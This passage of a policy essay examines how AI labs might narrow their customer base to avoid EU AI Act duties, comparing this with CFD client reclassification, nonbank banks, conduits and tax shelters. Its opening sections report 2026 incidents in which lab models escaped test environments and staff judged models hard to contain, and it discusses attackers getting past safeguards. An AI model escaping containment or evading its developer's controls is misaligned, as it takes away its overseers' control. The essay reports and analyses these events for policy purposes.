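It has also made the dispute over scope a practical one. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these events. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office's questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

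By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. People familiar with the matter suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In October, legal experts had questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, since both happened during testing.

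Incidents may also go unreported. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

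Even if the Act applies, some of its remedies suit products better than internal models. Soares notes that the AI Office can ask a provider to limit who in the EU can get a model, or to withdraw it from the market. But a model used only by staff has no customers whose access could be restricted. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might instead limit a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problem. That would address an escape much more directly, though the regulator would first have to know about the model.

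### Internal use under American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much clearer. It requires large frontier developers, which it defines by computing power and revenue, to publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from "the internal use of" their frontier models. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

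A Californian lab therefore can't avoid this duty by turning away outside customers. It can still postpone others, because the main disclosure duties in American state laws begin at deployment, as Huxiu notes. A lab that keeps a model to itself may have to manage the model's risks without having to tell the public much about it.

Illinois's SB 315 seems to cover some of the same cases from the start of 2027. Huxiu reports that development itself triggers regulation under the law. The law will also require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to the company could find problems in a model that no customer has seen. But Huxiu's account is short and second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than California's explicit wording, and it doesn't establish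 that every duty covers internal use.

The position in New York is less certain. The state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An escape like the one in July would be an obvious incident to report, but whether the law requires this for a model available only to staff depends on how it defines the models and incidents it covers.

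### When staff think a model is too dangerous to release

Internal deployment may become more common for reasons that have little to do with regulation. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

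OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The report describes a debate among staff, and neither company has announced an internal-only policy. The motive Axios describes is fear of the models, not a wish to escape duties. But a company could restrict a model for good reasons and still end up with fewer duties. If the narrow reading of the EU AI Act is right, a lab would have fewer obligations for a model it judged too dangerous to sell than for a safer model it released.

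Keeping such a model internal would stop criminals from signing up for it and careless customers from connecting it to their email or bank accounts. It would do less to reduce the risk of the model evading its developer's controls, because staff would still be running it. They might even give it broader access than any customer would, for instance to the company's own code and training systems. Anthropic's answer seems right for that kind of risk.

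A rule that applied only at release could also affect whether a lab releases a model at all. Suppose a lab expects to earn nearly as much by using a model to improve its other products as by selling access to it. Heavy duties on release and none on internal use could then lead it to keep the model in-house, where outsiders would have fewer chances to notice problems. California's approach reduces that incentive without requiring the lab to release anything.

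### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models better show how restricting users can work as a safety measure. In April 2026 the company limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding them. Outsiders could therefore confirm part of the danger Anthropic claimed, but not all of it.

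In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the current versions are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

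The same answer can be useful or dangerous depending on who receives it. A security engineer may need a working attack to check that a repair has closed a hole in a hospital's network, but a criminal could use the same attack to shut the hospital down. Checking who is asking addresses that risk directly, whereas refusing everyone would also hinder the engineer.

The split also seems a poor way to avoid regulation. Anthropic supplies both versions to outside users, so it can't claim that the underlying model has never left the company. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to the model regardless of which customers get which safeguards. Anthropic may also have commercial reasons for the split, such as avoiding blame for an attack, but the split could still reduce risk.

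The size of the reduction depends on leakage. An approved organisation might have a dishonest employee or lose a password, and a skilled attacker might get past Fable's safeguards and reach abilities the public version is supposed to withhold. Vetting also does little to reduce the risk from a model that acts against its users' wishes. An approved biomedical laboratory may only want to develop a vaccine, but be less able to contain a misbehaving agent than the agent's developer.

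## A natural experiment in finance: retail traders reclassified as professionals

AI companies rarely publish how much they earn from each type of user, but some financial firms do. On 1 August 2018, the European Union restricted how firms could sell a risky trading product to ordinary investors, but not how they could sell it to professionals. The same firms kept selling the product to both groups, and ordinary investors could apply to be reclassified as professionals. The change was close to a natural experiment, in which a rule changes for some people and not others for reasons outside researchers' control.

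### Contracts for difference and leverage

A contract for difference (CFD) is a bet between a trader and a firm on whether the price of a share, currency or other asset will rise or fall. The trader never owns the asset. When the contract ends, they settle the change in price, usually in cash.

Leverage lets traders bet more than they deposit. At 30:1, a deposit of €1,000 supports a position of €30,000. If the price moves 1% in the trader's favour, the trader gains €300. If it moves a little over 3% the other way, the trader loses the whole deposit, and a sudden larger move could leave the trader in debt. About 80% of customers lose money on CFDs, according to Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2022).

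The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, introduced the restrictions, which its *Technical Advice to the Commission on the effects of product intervention measures* (2020) describes. Leverage for retail clients could not exceed 30:1 on major currency pairs, 5:1 on individual shares and 2:1 on cryptocurrencies. Firms had to start closing a client's positions once the account fell to half the required deposit, and clients could not lose more than the money in their account. Firms also had to publish the percentage of their retail accounts that lost money and stop offering bonuses for trading. ESMA's measures were temporary and ended in July 2019, but nearly all national regulators in the EU adopted their own.

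These limits protected clients but also threatened the firms' income. Plus500's *Preliminary Unaudited Results for the year ended 31 December 2018* (2019) attributes the vast majority of the company's revenue over the previous five years to trading spreads and overnight charges. A client limited to a sixth of their former position will usually pay much less of both.

### How a retail client becomes a professional

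Banks and large companies count as professional clients automatically. An individual starts as a retail client but can ask a firm, in writing, to be treated as a professional. EU regulators call such people professional clients on request, and British firms call them elective professionals. The firm must warn them about the protections they will lose, assess their expertise, experience and knowledge, and be reasonably assured that they can make their own decisions and understand the risks.

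There is a numerical test too, which Burness Paull's *Client categorisation* calls the "2 of 3" criteria. The client must meet at least two of these:

- about ten sizeable trades per quarter over the previous four quarters
- a portfolio of cash and investments worth more than €500,000
- at least a year's work in a relevant job in finance

ESMA treats meeting two of the criteria as only an indication that a client may be suitable, so firms shouldn't accept such clients automatically. But the firm runs the assessment itself and stands to earn more if the client passes. A provider that classifies its own AI system under the AI Act has a similar conflict of interest.

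### What the companies reported

IG Group, a large British CFD firm, began taking online applications for professional status in mid-November 2017, four months before ESMA announced its measures. The company already had reason to expect such measures because the FCA had been consulting on restrictions since December 2016. IG Group's *Trading Update and Capital Markets Day* (2018) reports about 15,000 applications by 23 May 2018. IG had rejected more than three-quarters of the applicants, and 3,800 of its clients were professionals. Those professionals had generated over 35% of its British and EU revenue from leveraged products in the previous three months.

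The professionals' share kept growing. It was over 40% in the three months to June, according to IG Group's *Results for the year ended 31 May 2018* (2018), and over 50% in the quarter to August, according to Golovtchenko's *IG Group Reports Q1 Figures, APAC Revenues Surpass EMEA* (2018). The new limits applied in only the last month of that quarter. In the next quarter, the first they fully covered, the share was 69%.

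IG Group's *Net trading revenue was £108.0m, 12% lower than in Q2 FY19* (2019) reports that between December 2018 and February 2019, 5,200 professionals in Britain and the EU generated £37.1 million in revenue, while 46,600 retail clients generated £19.8 million. Professionals made up a tenth of these clients but supplied 65% of the revenue, or about £7,100 each compared with £425 for each retail client.

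Plus500 expected a similar pattern before the limits took effect. It estimated that 12% of its customers in the European Economic Area might qualify as professionals, and that they produced about 75% of its revenue there. According to FF News (2018), its board believed that offering these customers professional status put the company in a strong position to keep that revenue under the new rules.

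By the end of the year, 16,475 customers had applied and Plus500 had approved 7,229 of them, or 44%. Finance Magnates (2018) reported that professionals supplied around 20% of the company's revenue in the area in the second quarter of 2018 and 38% in the third. They supplied 61% over the second half as a whole, although they made up only 5% of active customers. Their share in the final quarter must therefore have been roughly three-quarters, about what the company had expected.

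CMC Markets, another British firm, published less detail. It reported in *FCA Consultation* (2018) that elective professionals accounted for over 40% of its British and European revenue in December 2018.

The pattern extended beyond these three companies. ESMA's *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1636* (2018), which renewed the restrictions, noted that national authorities had seen more clients treated as professionals on request in August 2018 than in August 2017. ESMA also knew that some firms were advertising the option to retail clients.

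### How much the rule change explains

The firms clearly saw professional status as a way to limit the damage from the new rules. IG Group listed its online application process for that status first among the steps it had taken to keep delivering for shareholders "under a more restrictive regulatory environment". Its estimate that the measures would have cut its past revenue by about 10% already included the income it expected from professionals. Wanting to keep customers doesn't show that the firms wanted to misclassify them.

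However, the growth in the professionals' share of revenue overstates how many people changed category. At IG, the share almost doubled between May and November 2018, while the number of professionals rose only from 3,800 to about 5,200. The share rose partly because retail clients were trading less under the new limits, which would have raised it even if professionals had traded exactly as before.

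At the same time, interest in cryptocurrencies, which had boosted trading in late 2017 and early 2018, faded, and markets were quiet for part of 2018. Comparing regions helps a little to separate the effect of the rules from these other changes. In the nine months to February 2019, IG Group's revenue in Britain and the EU was 27% lower than a year earlier, while its revenue in the Asia-Pacific region, where the limits didn't apply, was 7% higher. The rules therefore probably caused much of the fall, though clients in different regions may also have reacted differently to the end of the cryptocurrency boom.

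Some of the growth elsewhere came from European clients, because IG let retail clients it considered appropriate apply to open accounts with its companies outside the EU. If their revenue is still counted under Britain and the EU, the decline there was 24% rather than 27%, which suggests that these clients brought in roughly £9 million over the nine months. The professionals who stayed in Britain and the EU brought in £83 million in the last six months of that period alone, so reclassification preserved far more revenue for IG than moving accounts abroad did.

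The restrictions still helped many retail clients. ESMA compared periods before and after the change and reported lower average trading costs, fewer forced closures of positions and fewer accounts in debt, though the share of profitable accounts stayed about the same. But some of the heaviest traders had left the retail category by then, so their departure could explain part of the improvement in the retail averages. ESMA also warned that the retail population had changed.

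### Warnings from regulators

In July 2019 ESMA published a statement about practices it had seen in the market. Its chair, Steven Maijoor, urged firms to respect the requirements and "not circumvent them using professional client status or third country entities" (ESMA, 2019). ESMA's original decision had already banned firms from knowingly taking part in circumvention. But the law lets clients ask for professional status, so a firm that reclassified a client after a proper assessment did nothing wrong.

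ESMA therefore focused on what led clients to request professional status. It told firms not to encourage or pressure anyone to apply, and gave "Enjoy higher leverage as a Pro" as an example of wording that would break this rule. Even a neutral comparison of the leverage available to retail and professional clients would count as an incentive. The statement also covered firms that moved clients outside the EU's reach, some by comparing the leverage their overseas companies offered and some by automatically sending EU visitors to an overseas company's website.

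The problem continued in Britain after it left the EU. In 2022 the FCA reported that some of the worst firms were giving customers inducements to become professionals even though they didn't meet the criteria. On 30 October 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA highlights concerns about investor protections in the CFD sector*, 2025), it warned that firms were using high-pressure techniques to get investors to claim they were professionals, and that some were redirecting clients to associated firms overseas.

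According to the FCA, the retail protections stop nearly 400,000 people a year from risking more than their original stake, and are worth between £267 million and £451 million. These estimates come from the policy paper for Britain's 2019 restrictions, so they don't measure what reclassified clients have since lost.

Seven years of warnings show that the practice persisted, but they don't show how common it was. The FCA's *Client categorisation and conflicts of interest* (2025), a consultation which proposed rewriting the client test, describes poor practice in "pockets of the market". Some firms took clients' word that they qualified, or presented professional status as a promotion. The FCA believed the remaining risk of serious harm affected small numbers of consumers. It estimated that Britain had about 54,000 elective professionals across all kinds of investment firm, but it couldn't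 estimate how many firms had misclassified clients.

### Were the new professionals really professional?

Much of the reclassification has a fairly innocent explanation. IG Group had previously classed the vast majority of its clients as retail by default, and before the limits, experienced traders had little reason to request professional status. Many of the 3,800 may have met the test for years and applied only when retail status began to restrict them. IG's high rejection rate also suggests that its assessment was more than a formality. At Plus500, 89% of elective professionals had traded with the company for more than a year.

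But trading for a long time or trading often doesn't prove skill. Someone can meet one of the three criteria by making ten badly judged trades every quarter. Firms that responded to the FCA complained that the test treats frequent trading as a sign of knowledge, although many sophisticated investors trade rarely. Frequent trading also produces revenue, so the criteria would tend to select a CFD firm's most lucrative clients even if the firm applied them honestly. The concentration of revenue among professionals therefore isn't evidence of abuse.

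The acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. IG accepted less than a quarter of applicants up to May 2018 and 14% of the 1,425 who applied in the winter of 2018–19, while Plus500 accepted 44% in 2018. Plus500 may have been more lenient, or it may have encouraged only the clients most likely to qualify to apply. An outsider would need a sample of the applications to find out.

Neither the firms nor the regulators seem to have published data on losses among reclassified clients. Firms must publish the percentage of losing accounts only for retail clients, so a client's losses drop out of that figure once they become a professional. The change of status therefore removes some of the evidence needed to judge it. A provider that stays off the AI Act's register by limiting its customers would leave a similar gap in the evidence.

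Individual disputes do show that some clients were wrongly classified. Linear Investments classified a client as a professional, and he then lost money on a high-risk strategy involving CFDs. The law firm Macfarlanes reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against British financial firms, found that Linear hadn't adequately assessed his expertise, experience and knowledge. His written explanation of his experience mentioned only "blue chip stocks", according to Burness Paull. The Court of Appeal ruled on 29 October 2025 that the ombudsman had been entitled to uphold his complaint.

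Professional clients who lost money may also have kept some protections. Plus500 continued to guarantee that no customer, including professionals, could lose more than their account balance, though its professionals still gave up the leverage limits. The danger of reclassification therefore depended partly on which protections each firm chose to keep.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The CFD case makes it more credible that many AI providers will change which customers they serve before the high-risk duties start in December 2027. IG and Plus500 prepared months before the CFD limits took effect, and they reclassified the customers who brought in the most money. If AI providers behave similarly, regulators who begin collecting data only when the duties start will miss the change. Providers will also have a stronger incentive to find a category with lighter duties for a few large customers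 than for many small ones.

The shift may not happen as quickly with AI, because traders could change category so easily. An IG client could apply online and, if accepted, keep using the same account. An AI provider can't change whether a customer is a police force or an insurer by approving a form. The closest AI equivalent is probably a chatbot that admits anyone who claims to be an adult or a clinician, though a clinician's licence number is easier to check than a trader's understanding of financial risk.

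The more important difference is who bears the risk. A trader who becomes a professional gives up his own protection, and he has at least asked to do so. According to Freshfields' *FCA flags weaknesses in financial crime client categorisation*, the Court of Appeal found in the Linear case that the ombudsman should have considered whether the client was partly to blame for his losses. A cautious trader may also prefer to keep the retail limits even if he qualifies to escape them.

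Many AI rules protect people who never make such a choice. In the example of the traveller-scoring tool, the provider and the airline agree on the sale, but the passenger bears most of the risk of a wrong score. The airline has less reason than a trader to worry about losing the protection, and even a perfect test of its expertise would not give the passenger a say in the decision.

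## The historical record in banking and tax

The CFD case covers a single product over a few years. Banks and taxpayers have worked around legal categories for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results. In several of the best-documented cases, a firm escaped a rule by giving up a type of customer or by choosing a partner that the law treated differently.

### Banks that stopped being banks

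The American Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 generally barred companies that owned banks from also running an industrial or retail business. It also required them to get a state's permission to buy a bank there. The Act applied only to companies that controlled a "bank", so its reach depended on the definition of that word.

Congress narrowed the definition twice, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corp.* (1986). The original version included industrial banks with limited checking services, although the Federal Reserve, which enforced the Act, saw no policy reason to regulate them. In 1966 Congress therefore limited the definition to institutions whose depositors had a legal right to withdraw their money on demand. In 1970 it added that a bank must make commercial loans, because a main purpose of the Act was to stop business credit from concentrating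 in too few hands.

An institution now had to offer both ordinary checking accounts and commercial loans to count as a bank, so it could avoid the Act by dropping either. Some institutions lent to businesses but offered NOW accounts instead of ordinary checking accounts. Customers could write cheques on a NOW account, but the institution kept a seldom-used right to demand notice before a withdrawal. Others offered ordinary checking accounts and gave up commercial loans. Both types became known as nonbank banks.

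An institution that gave up commercial loans gave up a class of borrower, much as an AI provider might give up a class of user. But many of these institutions bought commercial paper, which is short-term debt that companies sell to investors, so businesses could still get credit from them, though not by negotiating a loan.

The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Merrill Lynch, J.C. Penney and Gulf & Western were among the companies entering limited-service banking. Dimension Financial had applied to open 31 limited-service banks in 25 states. Another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, favoured these banks and had given preliminary approval to hundreds.

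The Federal Reserve tried to close the gap in 1984 by rewriting its regulation. The new rule treated a deposit as a demand deposit if the institution paid it on demand "as a matter of practice", and treated buying commercial paper as making a commercial loan. The agency argued that nonbank banks had an unfair advantage over regulated banks, mixed banking with commerce, and undermined the limits on interstate banking.

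The Supreme Court rejected the new definitions in January 1986, without dissent. It accepted that NOW accounts and checking accounts generally served the same purpose, and that there were good arguments for regulating the equivalents of banks. But Congress had listed specific transactions, and a bank's habit of allowing withdrawals did not give depositors a "legal right" to make them. Although the Federal Reserve also had a power to "prevent evasions" of the Act, the Court held that the agency could use it only within the boundaries Congress had set. An appeals court had earlier relied on the same power to block a nonbank bank owned by U.S. Trust, according to a Justice Department brief.

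According to the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, the ruling renewed congressional interest in the subject. In the Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987, Congress kept the old two-part test but added that an institution with federally insured deposits was generally a bank whatever loans it made. Deposit insurance was much harder to give up, since few savers would leave their money in an uninsured account.

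Congress let existing nonbank banks continue operating but limited their growth, and it exempted some industrial banks. The assets of industrial banks then grew from less than $4 billion in 1987 to more than $200 billion in 2006, and Merrill Lynch owned one of the largest. Not all of that growth was necessarily avoidance, but the exemption clearly attracted business.

A nonbank bank that made no commercial loans and bought no commercial paper did nothing to concentrate business credit, so with respect to that risk it was a case of genuine narrowing rather than a sham. But a department store that owned such a bank was still mixing banking with commerce. A restriction can therefore remove one of the risks a law addresses and leave another in place. Selling the traveller-scoring tool only to airlines would similarly remove only some of the risks.

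### Assets that left the bank while the risk stayed

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. Before the 2007 crisis, $100 of ordinary corporate loans typically required about $8 of capital. Capital costs more than borrowed money, so banks had a reason to look for ways to hold loans with less of it.

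Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied one of those ways, the asset-backed commercial paper conduit. A bank set up a separate company that bought loans and securities lasting three to five years. The company paid for them by selling debt, most of which came due within 30 days, and sold new debt as the old came due. The assets were formally outside the bank, but the bank guaranteed the debt because its buyers wanted a safe investment.

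How much capital the bank needed depended on the wording of the guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank promised to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, and regulators required as much capital as if it had kept the assets. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank promised to repay investors only if the assets weren't in default. Regulators treated this as cover for a temporary shortage of cash. American regulators required no capital for it at first, and from 2004 only a tenth of the normal amount.

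Banks then defined default so that it would almost always come too late to affect investors. The definition might depend on the share of borrowers behind on their payments, which rises over months, while the conduit's debt came due in days or weeks. If the assets went bad, investors could get their money back at the bank's expense before the assets counted as in default.

Acharya and colleagues studied ratings reports on nearly every conduit between 2001 and 2009. In January 2007 there were 301 conduits with about $1.2 trillion of debt. Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, sponsored 74% of this debt, and 61% of the debt had liquidity guarantees. The debt had stopped growing in late 2001, when American accounting authorities began a review after the collapse of Enron, and growth resumed in late 2004, after regulators confirmed the low capital requirement. Spain and Portugal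 required full capital for assets in conduits, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

The researchers also compared 126 large American and European banks. Banks with less equity relative to their assets tended to have more conduit debt with liquidity guarantees. This debt averaged 25% of a bank's equity, and an equity ratio 2.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a reduction in the debt of about 10% of equity. Credit guarantees, which protected investors in almost the same way but did not reduce the capital a bank had to hold, showed no such relationship. If banks had wanted conduits for a reason other than saving capital, the two guarantees would probably have shown a similar pattern.

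A rough calculation of profits supports this. The few banks that reported revenue from conduits earned about 0.1% of the conduits' assets a year. Holding full capital would have cost about 0.4%, so the business would have lost money without the lighter rules. In the earlier model's terms, R was smaller than C, and a bank that had to comply would have stayed out of the business.

In August 2007 investors became worried about mortgage securities and stopped renewing the debt. The amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. Only 2.5% of the July total had defaulted by the end of 2008, and none of the defaulted debt had a liquidity guarantee. If the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value, banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, while outside investors lost at most about $5 billion. These loss rates are assumed because no public data existed,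 but the split between banks and investors depends much less on them.

The conduits are a very clear case of arbitrage because they removed most of the capital requirement but left nearly all the risk in place. Nobody had to hide anything, since regulators had approved the treatment and industry publications described its advantages.

The banks were hurt by their own mistake. Over three days in August 2007, the shares of a bank whose conduit debt equalled its equity fell by about 1.1 percentage points more than those of a bank with no conduits. With a biased scoring tool, most of the harm would fall on passengers instead.

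### Mortgage lenders outside the banking rules

Business can also cross a regulatory perimeter when customers switch firms. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, studied this in the American mortgage market. They define a shadow bank as a lender that takes no deposits and so falls outside traditional banking regulation. Shadow banks made about 30% of new mortgages in 2007 and about 50% in 2015. Over those years bank regulation became stricter and online lending improved, so either could have caused the increase.

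To separate them, the researchers compared counties. They measured how strongly four kinds of new pressure affected each bank, then averaged these figures for each county, weighting each bank by its share of local mortgage lending in 2008. If regulation mattered, shadow banks should have gained most where the local banks were under the most pressure.

The table gives the results for a county one standard deviation more exposed than average. The last column shows the extra growth in shadow bank lending as a percentage of the county's total 2008 mortgage lending.

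| Pressure on local banks | Extra gain in shadow banks' market share | Extra growth in their lending |
|---|---|---|
| Building up capital after 2008 | 3.4 points | 3.4% |
| Stricter capital rules for the right to service mortgages | 1.9 points | 1.9% |
| Lawsuits over past mortgage lending | 2.0 points | 6.5% |
| Closure of a lenient regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision | 1.2 points | 5.2% |

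Shadow banks gained about 20 percentage points of market share in the average county, so each of these effects explains a noticeable part of the gain but far from all of it. The timing also fits, since shadow banks' share jumped in the most exposed counties in 2011, when the lenient regulator closed, and in 2013, when the servicing rule became final.

Buchak and colleagues then built a model of the market to estimate how much of the growth each cause explained. In the model, shadow banks would have gained about 12 points from stricter regulation alone and about 6 from better online lending technology alone. The researchers therefore attribute roughly 60% of the growth to regulation and 30% to technology, and leave the rest unexplained.

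The 60% figure is less direct than the county results. The researchers inferred the regulatory burden from banks losing customers to ordinary shadow banks even though both charged similar interest rates. They assumed that the difference in their service quality didn't change. The estimate would therefore count anything else that made banks reluctant to lend, such as caution after heavy losses, as regulation. The researchers had earlier put the shares at about 55% and 35%, so the split is approximate even on their own assumptions.

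They also warn against concluding that the shift was harmful. Shadow banks don't fund themselves with insured deposits, so having them make the loans may be safer for the banking system. But they depend heavily on government-backed institutions to buy or guarantee their mortgages.

This kind of migration should be harder under the AI Act. American banking rules depended on what kind of firm the lender was, so a borrower could get much the same mortgage from a firm the rules didn't cover. A border force can't escape the high-risk category by switching software companies, because any provider that sells it a traveller-scoring tool for border control has the same duties. It would have to get the scores through someone else, such as an airline.

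### How bunching reveals a response

Tax researchers can often measure how many people respond to a tax threshold without knowing anyone's motives. Suppose a person's tax bill jumps when their income passes 500,000 rupees. If nobody reacted, a chart of incomes would pass smoothly through that point. If people adjust their incomes to stay below it, the chart will have a spike just under 500,000, which economists call bunching, and a gap just above.

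*Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) applied this method to Pakistan's income tax, using the records of everyone who filed a personal return between 2006 and 2009. Pakistan suited the method because each tax bracket had a single rate that applied to a person's whole income. Crossing into a higher bracket therefore raised the tax on every rupee, which made each boundary a notch.

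Suppose the rate is 7.5% up to 500,000 rupees and 10% above. Someone who earns exactly 500,000 keeps 462,500. Someone who earns 505,000 keeps only 454,500, so they have worked more for less. Earning more doesn't pay until income reaches about 513,900. In general, if the rate rises from t to t + Δt at an income of z, the width of this range is

Δt × z / (1 − t − Δt)

No well-informed person who could freely choose their income would be in this range, so the people still there must face obstacles to adjusting, which economists call frictions. They may not know the rule, or their employer may set their pay.

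Kleven and Waseem used this to measure both the response to the notch and the frictions that limited it. They estimated what the distribution of incomes would have looked like without the notch. The extra people just below the boundary showed how much taxpayers had responded. The people who remained in the range where earning less would have left them with more money after tax showed how many were stuck. If 90% are stuck, only a tenth of those who would gain from moving have moved, so bunching would be ten times as large without frictions.

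The researchers found clear bunching below every notch and fewer taxpayers than expected above it. Both effects were much stronger among the self-employed than among wage earners. About 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed stayed in income ranges where they would have gained by earning less. Without frictions, bunching would therefore have been about ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed.

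People can respond strongly to a notch even if they aren't very sensitive to tax, that is, if the underlying elasticity is small. An elasticity of 0.1 means that people raise their income by only 0.1% when the share they keep goes up by 1%. At that elasticity, with the rates in the example and no frictions, the notch would still attract people who would otherwise have earned up to about 545,000 rupees. Kleven and Waseem found modest elasticities behind the large responses.

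Bunching alone doesn't show how people changed their reported incomes. A shopkeeper could stay under the boundary by closing early, delaying an invoice until next year or hiding cash, and only hiding cash is evasion.

Waseem's doctoral thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, gives stronger evidence, also from Pakistan, that the tax line itself causes the bunching. Companies paid 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was greater. The two were equal when profit was 1.43% of turnover. Below that point, a company saved nothing more by exaggerating its costs, because its tax no longer depended on profit.

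In 24,290 annual returns, companies clustered sharply at 1.43%, a figure with no other commercial significance. The cluster disappeared when the government suspended the minimum tax in 2008, and it moved to 2.86% when the government doubled the turnover tax rate in 2010. Waseem attributes most of the clustering to companies misreporting their costs, since the tax rules gave them little reason to change their real output at that point.

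These results suggest we shouldn't assume that AI providers will respond quickly to a favourable line. Many Pakistani taxpayers passed up an obvious gain, although the number who did so fell slowly over the years. A software company with lawyers and control over its own contracts is probably more like the self-employed than like wage earners. But some companies won't notice the opportunity, and others may not want to renegotiate with their customers.

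### Tax shelters that needed a tax-exempt partner

The closest tax parallel to choosing an unregulated user comes from leasing. The owner of a train can usually deduct part of its cost from taxable income each year, a deduction known as depreciation. The deduction is worthless to a city transit authority, which pays no income tax, but it would lower the tax bill of a bank with large profits.

American tax law tried to stop taxable owners and tax-exempt users from trading tax benefits. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which advises Congress, explained that an owner had to spread depreciation over a longer period when it leased property to a tax-exempt entity. The law defined such entities to include federal, state and local governments, charities, and foreign entities and persons. The deduction therefore depended on the user's legal status. But the depreciation period also depended partly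 on the length of the lease, and some technological equipment received special treatment, so advisers could still look for ways around the rule.

They designed two main types of deal. In a lease-in/lease-out deal, or LILO, a bank took a long lease of the authority's trains and immediately leased them back to the authority for a shorter period. The bank paid much of its rent at the start and deducted it. Treasury regulations and a ruling by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) effectively ended new LILOs in 1999. Promoters then turned to the sale-in/lease-out deal, or SILO, in which the bank claimed to have bought the trains and deducted depreciation instead of rent.

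Suppose the bank pays $100 million for the trains, much of it borrowed. The authority puts $95 million into accounts that will cover all its rent and the price of buying the trains back when the lease ends. It keeps the other $5 million as its reward. The trains run on the same lines with the same drivers, and the bank faces little risk because the authority has already set aside the money to pay it.

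The bank's profit came from delaying tax. If a deduction saves the bank $3.5 million in tax today and it pays that amount in 20 years, the later payment costs only about $1.1 million in today's money at 6% interest. The bank is about $2.4 million better off, at the public's expense. The IRS's *Notice 2005-13* (2005) called these deals tax avoidance transactions. It described the bank's partner as a "tax-indifferent person", meaning one who doesn't care how the law taxes the deal.

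Congress limited the tax benefits of these leases in the American Jobs Creation Act, which President Bush signed on 22 October 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Implications of SILOs, QTEs, and Other Leasing Transactions with Tax-Exempt Entities*, the leasing provisions were major revenue raisers in both the House and Senate versions. A new section 470 of the tax code, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 470 Limitation on deductions allocable to property*, disallowed a loss on property used by a tax-exempt entity and carried it forward to the next year. A bank could still set its deductions against income from the trains, but it could no longer use the excess to reduce tax on its other profits.

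This removed the benefit without requiring the IRS to prove why anyone had signed a lease. Tax Notes' *SILOs and LILOs Demystified* (2010) gives the cut-off date as 12 March 2004, months before the Act became law, so companies couldn't rush to sign deals while Congress debated. The section exempts leases in which the investor takes a real financial risk.

Because of a cross-reference, however, the new limit also seemed to apply to ordinary partnerships that had a tax-exempt or foreign partner but had never taken part in a leasing deal. Laffie reports in *SILO legislation* that the American accountants' institute wrote to Congress in March 2005 to ask for immediate relief. Some partnerships were holding back tax forms until they knew how to report their losses.

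The transit authorities had also taken on some risk. Many deals relied on a guarantee from the insurer AIG. When AIG lost its high credit rating in 2008, some banks could demand payments from the authorities, including Washington's.

The parallel with user-class arbitrage is close because the partner's legal status was the reason for the deal. A bank could have leased trains from a profitable private railway, but the railway would have wanted to keep its own deductions. The motive is easier to see than it would be in AI, because a SILO hardly changed how anyone used the trains and the bank had little to gain apart from the tax savings. An airline that buys a traveller-scoring tool, however, may have a good use for it, so the sale could make sense even without the AI Act.

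### Changing who decides a worker's status

Britain's off-payroll working rules, often called IR35, show what can happen when lawmakers change who applies a category without changing the category itself. A computer engineer who does the same work as a client's employees might set up a company and invoice the client through it. The engineer can then take much of the money as dividends, which are taxed less than a salary, and the client avoids employer social security contributions.

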